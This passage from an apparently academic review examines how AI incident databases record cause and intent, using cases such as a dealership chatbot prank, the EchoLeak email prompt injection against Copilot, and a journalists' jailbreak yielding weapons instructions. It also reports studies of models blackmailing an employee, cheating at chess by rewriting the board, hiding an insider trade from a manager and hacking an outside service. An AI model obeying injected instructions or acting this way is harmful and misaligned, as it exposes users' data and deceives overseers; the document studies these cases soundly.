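Other fields record what triggered the event, how it became public and whether it harmed anyone. A coder can therefore list an attacker's hidden instructions as the trigger and still record that the agent acted.

A label like "AI" can hide whether an adversary provoked the failure. Only 82 of the 380 records in which the agent acted are classed as safety failures, meaning that no adversary triggered them. The other 298, or 78%, came from attacks, vulnerability reports and research demonstrations. These shares are weak evidence of how often agents fail unprovoked in everyday use, because security researchers publish a great deal and most companies publish very little. Kumar and colleagues make the same point about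 their counts, and they disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

The registry has a value for elicited responses, but only two records use it. Kumar and colleagues exclude ordinary text-only jailbreaks, such as a user talking a chatbot into saying something vile, unless a concrete security or safety control failed. Most events that would fit the value therefore never enter the registry.

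The causal role can still be hard to decide. Kumar and colleagues marked it as debatable in 113 records, almost a quarter of the total. They then showed, as few incident schemes do, how much these disputed judgements affected one result, the share of agent-acted records in which someone suffered real harm. The share was 33% with the original codes and 32% without the debatable records. Recoding every debatable record to move the share as far as possible in either direction gave a range of 27% to 42%.

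### A prompt injection, taken apart

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose a framework for investigating single incidents. They divide causes into three groups:

- System factors come from how people built the agent. They include training data, training methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the software that connects the model to its tools.
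- Contextual factors come from the situation, such as the task, the available tools and the information the agent reads.
- Cognitive errors are observable failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out an action. Ezell and colleagues use the term without assuming that an agent thinks like a person.

The groups form a chain. System and contextual factors lead to a cognitive error, which leads to the incident.

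Their first example is a prompt injection that causes an agent to send a user's private information to a stranger. One system factor might be that the software did not filter incoming text well enough. A contextual factor would be the web page containing the malicious instructions. The developer can improve the filtering, and whoever runs the agent can block sites known to contain such instructions. Both can act without first deciding which factor was the main cause.

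Ezell and colleagues add the third group when they analyse EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office software. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data, and Microsoft fixed the flaw after they reported it. The system factors were the failures of Copilot's software to catch the malicious email coming in and the confidential data going out. The contextual factor was an attacker's email in an inbox that Copilot could read.

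The cognitive error is uncertain because public accounts do not establish whether Copilot misidentified the hidden commands as a request from its user, or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. The remedy depends on which happened. The developer would need to improve the model's ability to distinguish trusted from untrusted text in the first case, and train it to refuse malicious commands in the second.

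To find out, an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's written reasoning and a history of changes to Copilot's defences. Even the written reasoning might not help, because models do not always reason as their text suggests. The evidence may also disappear quickly. Ezell and colleagues note that Anthropic deletes inputs and outputs after 30 days by default, though it can keep those that violate its policies for up to two years. Public databases have almost none of this material, so Ezell and colleagues think the databases cannot identify the causes of particular incidents.

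The framework also fits the Tahoe incident. One of its contextual factors is a conflict between instructions, which Ezell and colleagues illustrate with a car dealership's chatbot that helps a user with unrelated research. Bakke's instruction to agree with everything similarly conflicted with the chatbot's job. The corresponding system factor would be that the software did not give the dealership's instructions priority over a customer's.

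However, the framework treats an attacker as part of the surroundings, like a broken tool or an out-of-date web page. This is sensible for prevention, since a developer cannot reform attackers but can assume they exist. But it does not help anyone decide whether to blame the attacker, the developer or the deployer. The boundary between system and context is also loose, and Ezell and colleagues advise analysts to put a factor wherever it best helps them find a remedy. Two competent investigators could therefore sort the same facts differently, which makes the framework better for studying one incident than for counting many.

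To compare the schemes, suppose an attacker actually used such an email to steal an employee's data. The incident would likely receive the codes below.

| Scheme | Likely record | Where the attacker appears |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database roles | Maker as developer; employer and attacker as deployers; employee as harmed party | Among the deployers |
| MIT entity field | "AI" or "Human" | Nowhere, or within "Human" |
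| GMF | One or more technical faults, such as unsafe access | Only in quotations or comments |
| Agent Incident Registry | Agent acted; indirect prompt injection; real harm | As the source of the trigger |
| Ezell and colleagues | Weak filtering; malicious email; hidden commands obeyed | As part of the context |

### Whether naming a party brings accountability

One reason to name a responsible party is that it might then have to answer for the harm. Richards and colleagues tested this idea on the AI Incident Database, which held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports on 10 March 2025. They sorted the incidents by whether the record identified the developer and the deployer, then looked at which had drawn a response.

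The records identified both parties in 71.5% of incidents, and in almost 45% of all incidents the two were the same. Many of these incidents involved large technology companies, and 41 were crashes of Tesla cars. Neither party was known in 9.4% of incidents, and four-fifths of those involved deepfakes, which people can easily share under a false name.

Incidents in which one organisation was both developer and deployer drew responses less often than incidents in which both parties were unknown, the opposite of what would be expected if naming a party produced accountability. The first group made up 45% of the database but only 33% of the incidents with a response, while the second made up 9.4% of the database and 29% of the incidents with a response. Only 48 incidents had any response, so these shares correspond to about 16 of 433 incidents in the first group and 14 of 90 in the second, or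 roughly 4% against 15%.

But most of these responses did not come from the parties responsible. The database's editors intended the tag for official statements by developers and deployers. Richards and colleagues found that only 5 of the 163 tagged reports met that definition. Many of the others recorded what victims, schools, police and politicians had done.

A case from Westfield, New Jersey, shows why an unknown culprit can provoke a bigger reaction. In 2023, students at a high school circulated fake nude images of female classmates. The police had no images to work from, and the victims had little legal recourse. People demanded a new law because they could hold nobody to account under existing law. Parents organised, one of the girls lobbied in Washington with her mother, and two members of Congress reintroduced a bill against such images. The database lists 21 responses to this incident.

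A company may have little reason to say much even when everyone can identify it. Of the incidents in which one organisation both developed and deployed the system and users were harmed, seven drew responses. In three, legislators held the company to account, partly through existing trading and data laws. The other four mostly led to minor responses, such as a statement or the temporary removal of a feature. After Tay, Microsoft published a blog post, but when a later Microsoft incident harmed an organisation instead of ordinary users, the company opened an official investigation within a month. Richards and colleagues conclude that the law and the victim's power matter more than whether the responsible party is known.

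Companies that do comment often blame someone else. When journalists accused *Sports Illustrated* of publishing articles by invented authors, its publisher said that an outside supplier had provided the articles and promised that humans wrote them. The developer of an inaccurate tool for predicting sepsis pointed out that hospitals could adjust it. When someone provokes a failure, that person is even more convenient to blame. Richards and colleagues found no responses in cases where other businesses had deployed a large company's language model, but the Tahoe record now includes Fullpath's defence of its chatbot.

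The study gives good evidence that naming a company rarely gets a useful explanation from it, since there were only five official responses in 4,743 reports. The evidence that unknown culprits attract more accountability is much weaker, because the editors tagged responses inconsistently, a few controversial incidents supplied many of the responses, and a public outcry does not mean that anyone answered for the harm. Richards and colleagues also did not separate provoked failures from the rest, so a record could count as having known parties even if it left out whoever provoked the failure, as the Tay record does.

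Their categories also depend on how editors fill in the deployer field. Richards and colleagues treated an entry such as "unknown-hacker" as unknown. Under the current guide, an editor would enter a class such as "scammers" or "deepfake creators", and anyone repeating the study would have to decide whether that counts as a known party. If it does, the share of incidents with unknown parties could fall sharply even if no more culprits had been identified.

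## How databases code intent

Databases use an intent field to separate intended harms from unintended ones. When a failure is provoked, often one party intends it and another does not. Chris Bakke wanted the dealership's chatbot to sell him a car for a dollar and the dealership did not, so a coder who can enter only one value has to decide whose intent counts. The MIT taxonomy's intent field covers far more incidents in the AI Incident Database than any other intent field, but the taxonomy does not specify whose intent to code.

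### An expected outcome of whose goal?

Under the MIT taxonomy, a harm is "Intentional" if the source presents it as an expected outcome of pursuing a goal and "Unintentional" if the source presents it as an unexpected one. "Other" covers harms whose intent is unclear or that could come about either way. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) attributes the goal to "an entity" without specifying which one. This most naturally means whichever party the coder entered as the main cause. But one of the paper's examples of an intentional risk is an AI that someone has programmed to deceive people, and there the intention is the programmer's even though the AI does the deceiving.

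The definition also depends on what someone expected rather than what they wanted. A company that releases a chatbot to millions of people expects some of them to jailbreak it. Under a literal reading, each successful jailbreak would be an intentional outcome of the company's pursuit of customers. The wording allows coders to classify jailbreaks this way, though few would.

Slattery and colleagues adapted their taxonomy from a grid by Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*. The grid sorts dangerous AI systems by whether they became dangerous before or after deployment, and by four causes:

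- On Purpose: people make the system dangerous deliberately.
- By Mistake: people design it badly or give it a careless command.
- Environment: something in the surroundings alters it, such as a cosmic ray that flips a bit in its memory.
- Independently: the system changes itself.

This grid attributes intent only to people, and provocation clearly fits in it. Yampolskiy's "On Purpose" category includes lying to an AI and ordering it to do something illegal or dangerous. Colin Fraser lied to the Watsonville chatbot when he got a discount by posing as a manager. Yampolskiy was worried about systems far more dangerous than a sales chatbot, but a coder using the grid would at least have recorded that someone provoked the failure.

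Slattery and colleagues tried the grid on a sample of risks and revised it over three rounds. They eventually split Yampolskiy's single list of causes into two fields, who caused the harm and whether it was expected. The split makes it easy to count all the harms that people cause, whether through malice or carelessness. It also added a combination missing from the grid, an AI that causes harm intentionally, and changed how provoked failures are classified. The AI Incident Database lists the one-dollar Tahoe as "AI" and "Unintentional", nearly the opposite of Yampolskiy's "On Purpose".

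### At least 127 incidents

The combination of "AI" and "Intentional" is common. The AI Incident Database publishes totals for each field but not for pairs of values. In the copy from July 2026, the totals were:

| Field | Counts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | 416 intentional, 560 unintentional, 12 other | 988 |
| Entity | 699 AI, 281 human, 8 other | 988 |

Both rows add up to 988, so each incident has one value in each field. Suppose that every incident under "Human" and every incident under the entity value "Other" was intentional. Those would account for 289 of the 416 intentional incidents, and the rest must have "AI" as their cause:

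416 − 281 − 8 = 127

That is 13% of all the incidents and 31% of the intentional ones, and it is a minimum. Each human-caused incident that was an accident raises it by one. If a tenth of the human-caused incidents were accidents, the figure would be about 155. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 657*, about private conversations exposed through a ChatGPT account, has "Other" in both fields, so at most seven of the eight "Other" incidents can be intentional. That raises the minimum to 128.

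At least three kinds of event could be coded as intentional harm by AI. An employer might install software to spy on its staff, and the software works as intended. A fraudster might use a cloned voice, which the coder attributes to "AI" because the AI generated it, although the taxonomy's description of "Human" includes improper use. Or a model might deceive its user in order to finish a task. In the first two cases the intention is a person's, and only the third resembles what most people would imagine on hearing that AI had intentionally harmed someone.

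The third kind is probably the rarest of the three. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident Timeline* shows that systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents. People mostly use such systems for their own purposes. The timeline also shows the intentional share rising every year from 2021 to 2025. The totals show that "Intentional" covers more than malicious misuse. Only 283 incidents are classed under "Malicious actors & misuse", so at least 133 intentional incidents are of some other type. Many of these may involve systems that worked as their owners planned. Others may still involve malice, since the taxonomy puts AI-made images of child abuse under toxic content.

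Slattery's team coded risks by hand from published documents and gave between 8% and 10% of the risks the values "AI" and "Intentional", so automated coding did not create this odd pair. But many of those documents discuss future AI systems that pursue their own goals, and the pair is a sensible description of such systems. It means something different when the source is a news report about a cloned voice.

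The team also used "Other" much more often, giving that intent value to 30% of risks, compared with about 1% of incidents. Slattery and colleagues wanted coders to record what each source presented and not to infer intent. News reports may be clearer about intent than lists of risks are, but a jailbreak that the user wanted and the company did not seems a good candidate for "Other", and only 12 incidents have that label.

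*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) reports that the language model writes a short justification for each code it assigns. Reading a sample of the justifications for these incidents would show whose goal the codes refer to, and therefore what the pair usually means. Publishing the totals for each pair of values would be even easier.

### CSET's narrower questions

Before the MIT codes, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology tried two other ways of recording intent that made it clearer whose intent was meant. Its first taxonomy had a field called "Probable level of intent". The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page defines an incident as "Deliberate or expected" if the system very probably acted more or less as at least one party responsible for it expected. An incident was an "Accident" if the harm very probably arose because the system acted unexpectedly. Annotators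 chose "Unclear" if the evidence was thin or contradictory.

Because of the words "at least one," an incident is coded as deliberate or expected if a supplier knew what its product would do, even if the customer did not. Only the expectations of responsible parties count, and the taxonomy treats a party as responsible only if it had operational control over the system, or over those who did. A fraudster running a copy of a voice-cloning program has that control, but a customer typing into a dealership's chat window does not, so Bakke's prank would be coded as an accident.

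CSET's annotators classified 72 incidents as "Accident", 24 as "Unclear" and only 4 as "Deliberate or expected". That last category makes up 4% of the total, compared with 42% for "Intentional" in the MIT field. The definitions explain only part of the gap. CSET's annotators were also working mostly on older incidents, from before fraudsters had cheap voice cloning and image generation.

CSET's second taxonomy replaced this field with the question of whether the AI was "intentionally developed or deployed to perform the harm." If it was, annotators also recorded whether the harm that occurred was the one its makers expected. The question covers deployment, but its definition on the AI Incident Database refers only to systems designed to do harm. A scammer who uses an ordinary commercial voice generator has deployed it to do harm, but nobody designed it for that, so two careful annotators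 could give different answers.

Neither version can record the intentions of an outsider who provokes someone else's system. Annotators using the second taxonomy would enter "no" for a well-meant chatbot whether it gave an answer because of a jailbreak or gave the same answer unprompted. CSET stopped annotating in June 2024, after applying the second taxonomy to nearly 300 incidents.

CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* divides intentional harm into harm by design, misuse of AI and attacks on AI systems. The intent is that of the designer, the user and the attacker respectively, so the coder no longer has to guess whose intent is meant. A jailbreak could still be coded as either misuse or an attack, depending on whether the coder gives more weight to what the user wanted or to how the user got it.

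### What editors leave out

The AI Incident Database's own fields do not include intent. Atherton and McGregor offer editors three "lenses" instead:

- Misuse: someone intentionally uses AI to cause or assist harm.
- Failure: a system does something harmful that is contrary to its task or to reasonable expectations.
- Security: an attacker exploits a vulnerability or an unsafe set of permissions.

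The lenses can overlap, because Atherton and McGregor treat them as aids to analysis rather than exclusive types. If a criminal jailbreaks a chatbot to get instructions for a weapon, and uses them, all three apply. The criminal misused the chatbot, the chatbot failed to refuse the request, and the jailbreak exploited a weakness. Applying all three lenses describes a provoked failure better than any single value could. But editors do not enter the lenses in a database field, so nobody can search or count incidents by lens.

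Atherton and McGregor also advise editors to keep speculation about motives and their own interpretations of intent out of incident descriptions. This is sound advice for a public database that names people, many of whom face allegations that no court has tested. It also makes sense because the available evidence, such as Fraser's transcript, may not show the user's motive.

Editors have to make some judgment about intent, because the guide's definition of a deployer includes anyone who "intentionally used" the system. But they only need to judge whether someone used it deliberately, not why. They can write descriptions the same way, reporting what the provoking party did but not what that person hoped to achieve. The phrase "a user's crafted prompt" in the record of the Tahoe incident is an example. If editors also leave out the prompt because they are cautious about motives, they lose the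 fact that matters most for interpreting the failure.

### One jailbreak, several intentions

In October 2025, NBC News reported that its journalists had used a publicly documented jailbreak on four OpenAI models. The models repeatedly gave them instructions for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1238* lists OpenAI and its models as the developers and deployers, and the public among the harmed parties. The journalists do not appear in any of these fields.

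The machine-assigned codes are "AI" for the entity, "Unintentional" for intent and "Malicious actors & misuse" for the type of risk. The last two are each defensible, though they seem contradictory together. The type of risk describes what a terrorist could do with the answers, while the intent code fits OpenAI, which had trained its models to refuse. Neither describes the journalists, who got the output they sought and wanted nobody hurt.

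The value depends on whose view the coder takes, and on whether the coder asks about the output or about the harm that might follow:

| Party | Did it intend the output? | Did it intend harm? |
|---|---|---|
| The journalists | Yes | No |
| A criminal using the same prompt | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | No, though it knew that jailbreaks happen | No |
| The model | Disputed | Disputed |

A single field could record only one row of this table, and the scheme would have to specify which. The MIT field specifies neither the party nor the outcome, so two incidents with the same value may involve different parties' intent about different outcomes. The most useful entry for a reader trying to prevent the next jailbreak would be that a user deliberately sought the output, while whether that user also wanted to hurt someone matters more to the police.

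Recoding would help a little even without a new field. In the 2026 version of their paper, Slattery and colleagues define the entity value "Other" to include risks that arise from the interaction of a person and an AI, rather than from either alone. About a fifth of their risks have that value. The AI Incident Database's description of "Other" does not mention interaction. Under the newer wording, a coder could reasonably move most jailbreaks to "Other".

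### Whether a model can intend an outcome

Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a language model can intend anything. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a definition of intent that is testable without first settling what goes on inside the model. An agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if some other action would be just as good for the agent, were it guaranteed to cause the same outcome. For example, Alice intends her plants to grow when she waters them, because she would not bother if they were certain to grow anyway.

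The definition separates what an agent wants from what it merely expects. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would not start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. So Bob intends to collect the money but not to destroy the car. Under the MIT field, the loss of the car would probably count as intentional, because it was an expected outcome of pursuing his goal. Lawyers call the narrower idea "direct intent" and a wider one, which includes almost certain side effects, "indirect intent".

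To apply this to a machine, Ward and colleagues treat the system as a function, Γ, that takes a causal model of a situation, M, and returns a way of behaving. The tester alters the situation so that the outcome will happen whatever the system does, which gives a new model, M′. The system intended the outcome if its behaviour changes:

Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M′)

The outcome must also belong to the smallest set of guaranteed outcomes that produces the change. Without that condition, a donor who gives to charity for several reasons would also count as intending to receive the charity's newsletter. Ward and colleagues prove that this test agrees with a definition based on the agent's own beliefs and goals if the agent behaves optimally in every altered situation and changes course only when it gains from it.

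In one test of GPT-4, a user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the definition, its first answer was intended to get him medical attention. In another test, GPT-4 had system instructions to make the user say "banana". It kept hinting until the user said the word, and did not stop when the user said "apple".

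In the banana test, GPT-4 met the definition even though its goal came entirely from the prompt. A jailbroken model could meet it in the same way. The user and the model would then both intend the output, and the model's intent would not make the user any less responsible for it.

A third test gave a less clear result. GPT-4 translated instructions for making the explosive C-4 from French into English, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Its behaviour changed once the outcome was guaranteed, so a simple application of the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues give two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what it was translating until the user named the explosive, in which case it did not intend to teach anyone to make it. Or it recognised the material all along, and the mention of C-4 made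 it give more weight to being harmless than to being helpful, in which case it may have intended to teach the user.

This is a serious problem for using the test on jailbreaks, because they often work by disguising a request, and the tester's added sentence can remove the disguise. The definition is also very broad. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that any system that adapts its behaviour can count as having intent under it. A thermostat adapts in this way when it switches off the heating in a warm room. The researchers think the label fits better the more a system resembles a rational agent, but they are unsure how closely language models resemble one.

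#### The objection from contrived tests

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, argues that researchers have been too quick to see intentions in AI behaviour. It compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people did not want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped that a chimpanzee called Nim would learn to sign in sentences. When he reviewed the recordings, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs.

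Summerfield and colleagues find the same weakness in some tests of AI. In a study of sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming, researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did, as one would expect if they were simply following instructions. In another study, a model blackmailed an employee over an affair in a scenario that put it under strong pressure and blocked other ways of reaching its goal. This showed that a model could resort to blackmail, but little about how often one would do so in ordinary work.

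Summerfield and colleagues also think that menacing stories make ordinary behaviour look sinister. If a model is instructed to recommend one dessert, then learns that another is better and wavers between the two, nobody worries. A model that wavers between finishing its task and obeying an order to shut down may be doing the same thing, but people cite it as evidence of a threat to humanity. The researchers compare models to actors, who can play a gangster convincingly without wanting to hurt anyone.

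Database coders rely on other people's accounts, so a source's wording can affect how they code intent. If researchers write that a model was "willing" to do harm, a coder following the instruction to record what the source presents has good reason to enter "AI" and "Intentional". The record then omits the researchers who arranged the scenario.

Ward and colleagues' approach addresses part of the objection. Their test compares behaviour in two conditions, which is the kind of control Summerfield and colleagues want. It also replaces loose talk of what a model wants with a stated criterion. But as the banana test shows, it does not distinguish a goal the model already had from one the prompt supplied, which is the distinction at issue in a provoked failure.

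Some findings also hold up against the criticism. Summerfield and colleagues accept that OpenAI's o3 cheated at chess, since it tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games. They are less convinced by the study's broader definition of cheating, which included unexpected moves that may just have been bad. A contrived test can be useful even if it doesn't show how often a behavior occurs. In one test, a model made an insider trade and hid it from its manager. The researchers called this result only "an existence proof", meaning that such behavior can happen.

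The comparison with actors is weaker for a system that can take real actions. An actor playing a blackmailer sends no real threats, but an agent with access to email can, and the harm to the victim is the same whether or not the agent is playing a part. The comparison still supports the caution against inferring a disposition from a single provoked episode.

Not every worrying case is the direct result of a script. OpenAI's models were taking a test when they broke into Hugging Face. The test explains why they were hacking but does not fully explain why they attacked an outsider, so the attack's target is better evidence about the models themselves.

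For now, an incident database would gain little from recording a model's intent in the same field as a person's. Evidence of a model's intent would have to come from repeated tests under altered conditions, perhaps along with the model's written reasoning, and news reports seldom include either. A coder can usually tell from a report what the provoking party asked for and whether the system went beyond it.

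### Devices and drugs

Medicine has much longer experience with users who depart from instructions, and its definitions are more precise. They depend on how the user's actions differ from a written baseline, and they distinguish deliberate departures from mistakes.

For medical devices, the international usability standard IEC 62366-1 takes normal use as the baseline, which means following the instructions or, if there are none, generally accepted practice. A use error is something the user does or fails to do that leads to a result other than the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected, such as pressing the wrong one of two similar buttons. Use is abnormal only if the user deliberately goes against normal use and the manufacturer could not reasonably do more to address the act through the user interface. Sabotage and reckless use are typical examples.

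The second condition makes the standard more demanding than an intent field, because the coder must consider what the manufacturer could reasonably have done as well as whether the user acted deliberately. Bakke acted deliberately and against the purpose of the dealership's chatbot. But Fullpath added protections soon afterwards, which suggests that it could reasonably have done more beforehand. By analogy with the standard, the prank might therefore not qualify as abnormal use.

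The baseline in European drug-safety guidance is a medicine's marketing authorisation, the official permission to sell it for stated purposes. Misuse is intentional and inappropriate use outside the terms of that authorisation. Off-label use is also intentional but has a medical purpose, such as treating a condition the authorisation does not cover. A medication error is an unintended failure in treatment. Another category covers misuse for an illegal purpose, such as drugging someone in order to assault them.

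These categories would separate several events that AI databases now mix together. Chris White's request for a computer program from the dealership's chatbot resembles off-label use, since it was harmless but unrelated to cars. Bakke's prank resembles misuse. A criminal who jailbreaks a model to build a weapon belongs in the category for illegal purposes, and a customer who mistypes a car's mileage has made an error.

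European drug-safety law counts a harmful, unintended response to a medicine as an adverse reaction even if the patient misused it, so a report can list the drug as the suspected cause and the misuse as a circumstance. The MIT entity field instead requires coders to choose between the product and its misuse.

The approach would be hardest to apply to general-purpose models. A medicine has a list of authorised uses and a dealership's chatbot has a specific purpose, but a model like ChatGPT will help with almost anything. The developer's usage policy could serve as a baseline, but the developer writes that policy and can change it, whereas a regulator must approve the terms for a medicine. These definitions also do not cover prompt injection, because the attacker is not a user. A scheme that borrowed them would need a separate entry for the attacker.

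## What sways the people and models that do the coding

Schemes for coding incidents leave some questions open, such as whose intent to record, and coders answer them using their own sense of who did what. The MIT tracker uses a language model to code incidents, but the model reads news reports written by people, and the tracker's makers check its codes against human judgements. Things other than the facts of the event can sway both human coders and models.

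### One bank hack, told ten ways

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies with almost 700 people in Britain and the United States. Each participant read a short account of a bank hack involving a man called Henry Brown and a widely used AI system, then rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could foresee the outcome. Participants also rated how likely the losses would have been without that party, a graded version of the but-for test.

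In the simplest version, Brown asks the AI to "generate money quickly" and the AI works out on its own that hacking bank accounts is the best way. Participants rated the AI much more causal than Brown (80.4 against 42.2) and more to blame (78.4 against 45). In their written reasons, they most often mentioned intent or foresight, followed by the AI's autonomy and the fact that it broke a norm.

The ratings reversed when Brown told the AI to get the money by infiltrating the bank's accounts. This version is the closest match to misuse, because the user chose both the goal and the means. Participants rated Brown as more causal (82 against 62.2) and far more to blame (86.7 against 47.4). But this version also calls Brown "a malicious user", which the other versions in that study do not, so the label may explain some of the change.

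The table gives average ratings for all ten versions. Where the AI has two scores, the first is for the language model that planned the hack and the second for the software tool that carried it out.

| Story | Cause: person | Cause: AI | Blame: person | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 42 | 80 | 45 | 78 |
| Same, but the money is for a political campaign | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
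| Person orders the hack | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hack | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |
| AI orders the hack, person carries it out | 84 | 56 | 87 | 57 |
| AI asks for money, person chooses to hack | 93 | 27 | 94 | 26 |
| Person orders the hack, developer ignored a warning | 86 | 54 | 88 | 49 |
| Person asks for money, AI chooses to hack, developer tested too little | 38 | 73 | 36 | 68 |
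| Person orders the hack, AI described in two parts | 89 | 52, 57 | 93 | 48, 50 |
| Person asks for money, two-part AI chooses to hack | 25 | 69, 78 | 28 | 70, 79 |

It made little difference whether the AI chose only the means or the goal as well. Participants seem to have cared mainly about who decided to commit the crime. But even when Brown had only mentioned that he wanted money for a campaign, they rated him 48 for cause.

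When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, participants judged a person more harshly than an AI for the same act. They rated an AI that followed an explicit order to hack at 62 for cause and 47 for blame, and a person who followed the same order at 84 and 87. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free to depart from its instructions.

Two versions add the company that developed the AI. In one, Brown orders the hack, and the developer had released the system to beat competitors even though its own tests showed that the system could suggest attacks on banks. Participants gave the developer 77.9 for cause, not far below Brown, and the highest foresight score of the three. In the other, Brown only asks for money, and the developer had tested the system too little. Participants gave the developer 81.8 for cause, about the same as the AI, and 82.2 for blame, clearly more than the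 AI.

Including the developer in the story also changed the but-for ratings. When Brown ordered the hack and the story did not mention a developer, participants rated the likelihood of the losses without Brown at 24 out of 100. With the developer included, they rated it at 59, perhaps because they expected somebody else to make the same request. They still gave Brown the highest score for cause, so they were evidently not using a but-for test to decide who caused the losses.

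Carro and Lagnado conclude that mentioning a developer takes some responsibility off the user but not off the AI. The evidence for this is thin. In the stories where Brown only asks for money, his score for cause was 50.9 without a developer and 38.1 with one, but the developer version also left out a paragraph about his political ambitions. In the first study, which also lacked that paragraph, he scored 42.2. The remaining difference of about four points could easily be chance.

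The effect of describing the AI as separate parts is better supported. Brown's score dropped to 25 when the story described a language model planning the hack and a separate tool carrying it out, even though his request was identical to the one in the first study. A coder who reads a technical account of an incident may therefore assign the user a smaller role than one who reads a short news story about it.

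### What the stories leave out

None of the ten stories involves a jailbreak. The AI never refuses, and no third party plants instructions for it to read. A refusal could change the ratings in either direction. A user who persists after being told no clearly knows the request is forbidden, which should increase the user's blame. But a system that refuses and then gives in has shown it was able to refuse, which may make it look more like the person who followed orders.

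*Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) suggests that a user's persistence may affect how people assign blame. Participants judged scenes in which an AI behaved badly, and in every scene some also faulted the human's handling of the AI. One said of a user who kept arguing, "You can always just walk away." If people fault a user for merely staying in a bad conversation, they would probably fault one who set out to create it.

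Carro and Lagnado note that someone who orders a hack may be testing the system's safety, and that participants might judge that person differently if the story made this clear. No published experiment seems to vary the provocation, for example by telling some participants that the user asked once and others that the user spent an hour pressuring the system.

Even so, the ratings fit poorly with some codes in the AI Incident Database. Chris Bakke chose the goal and the means when he got the dealership's chatbot to offer him a one-dollar car. The NBC journalists who jailbroke OpenAI's models also got what they asked for. If people judged these cases as they judged the order to hack, most would name the user as the main cause, but the database lists "AI" for both. The model that assigned those codes may have followed the taxonomy, which counts generating harmful content as an action by the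 AI. Still, a reader who assumes that "main cause" has its everyday meaning will misunderstand the chart.

### The coder's beliefs and the options on the form

Coders can also disagree because they hold different views about machines. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, asked 1,153 people about AI systems that rejected a job applicant or classed a hospital patient as non-urgent. Nobody provoked these systems, and the study's "users" were the deployers, namely the company and the hospital.

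Participants blamed developers and deployers heavily throughout. They blamed the hospital more if the patient died than if she got her medicine after a long wait, even though the system made the same decision in both cases. If the system gave a discriminatory reason for its decision, they blamed the developer more, but their blame of the AI barely increased.

How much participants blamed the AI depended mostly on whether they thought it made sense to blame a machine at all. A statistical model explained about 44% of the variation in blame when it included participants' stated reasons, and about 3% when it didn't. The 44% probably overstates the influence of prior beliefs, because some people may have made up a reason to fit a rating they had already given. Still, two careful coders could read the same report and disagree because one of them thinks software can never be the main cause of anything.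 A written rule in the coding scheme can prevent that disagreement, but more detailed news reports won't.

The list of permitted answers also matters. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, 2026) taught 199 Americans a simplified legal test of fault and asked them to divide 100% of the fault for an accidental harm among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI system. Each participant judged two cases, and 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one. The researchers then told everyone that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

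In 73% of the cases where the AI had a share, removing the AI moved at least some of that share to the user or the victim rather than to the company that deployed it. Much of this could be arithmetic, since scaling up the remaining shares to total 100% increases all of them. But in 27% of cases, the user or victim gained more than scaling would explain. One participant originally gave the victim 10%, the deployer 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. Without the AI, the participant raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, and cut the deployer's to 30%.

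In one of the study's cases, participants could not assign fault to the worst offender, a scammer. A fan clones an influencer's voice and posts fake recordings in which she cries that she has been kidnapped and begs her husband to save her. The scammer downloads them and uses one to trick him out of $100,000. The police never find the scammer. On average, participants divided fault close to the way the researchers had planned, with about 80% for the fan and 20% for the couple. A coder whose form has no place for an attacker is in much the same position, and the finished record will make the remaining parties look responsible for everything.

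Participants in the study had also answered yes-or-no questions about whether each party contributed to the harm, should have prevented it and could have prevented it. When these answers counted more heavily against one party than another, that party received at least as much fault 84% of the time, compared with 58% if the shares were shuffled at random. But when the answers about two parties were identical, their shares were within ten points of each other only 37% of the time. Participants were fairly consistent about which party was more at fault, but not about the size of each share. This suggests that a database could have its coders answer simple factual questions about each party, and that asking them for percentages would add little.

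Coders may also adjust their answers if they know the consequences, but Nguyen and colleagues found little sign of this. They showed some participants a legal rule under which a small change in fault could decide whether the victim got paid or who had to pay. Only 10 of 258 judgements crossed the rule's threshold, compared with 3 of 131 that crossed the same point in a comparison group whose rules had no such threshold. A few crossings look deliberate. For example, one participant cut the victim's share of fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to secure compensation, and repeated the earlier reasons almost word for word.

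*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) found that describing AI in human-like terms made little or no difference to how people ranked responsibility for harms. The study tested a common worry among critics of AI journalism, that such language distorts readers' views of responsibility. Participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by responsibility for various harms, before and after reading several pages about AI written in either human-like or plainer terms.

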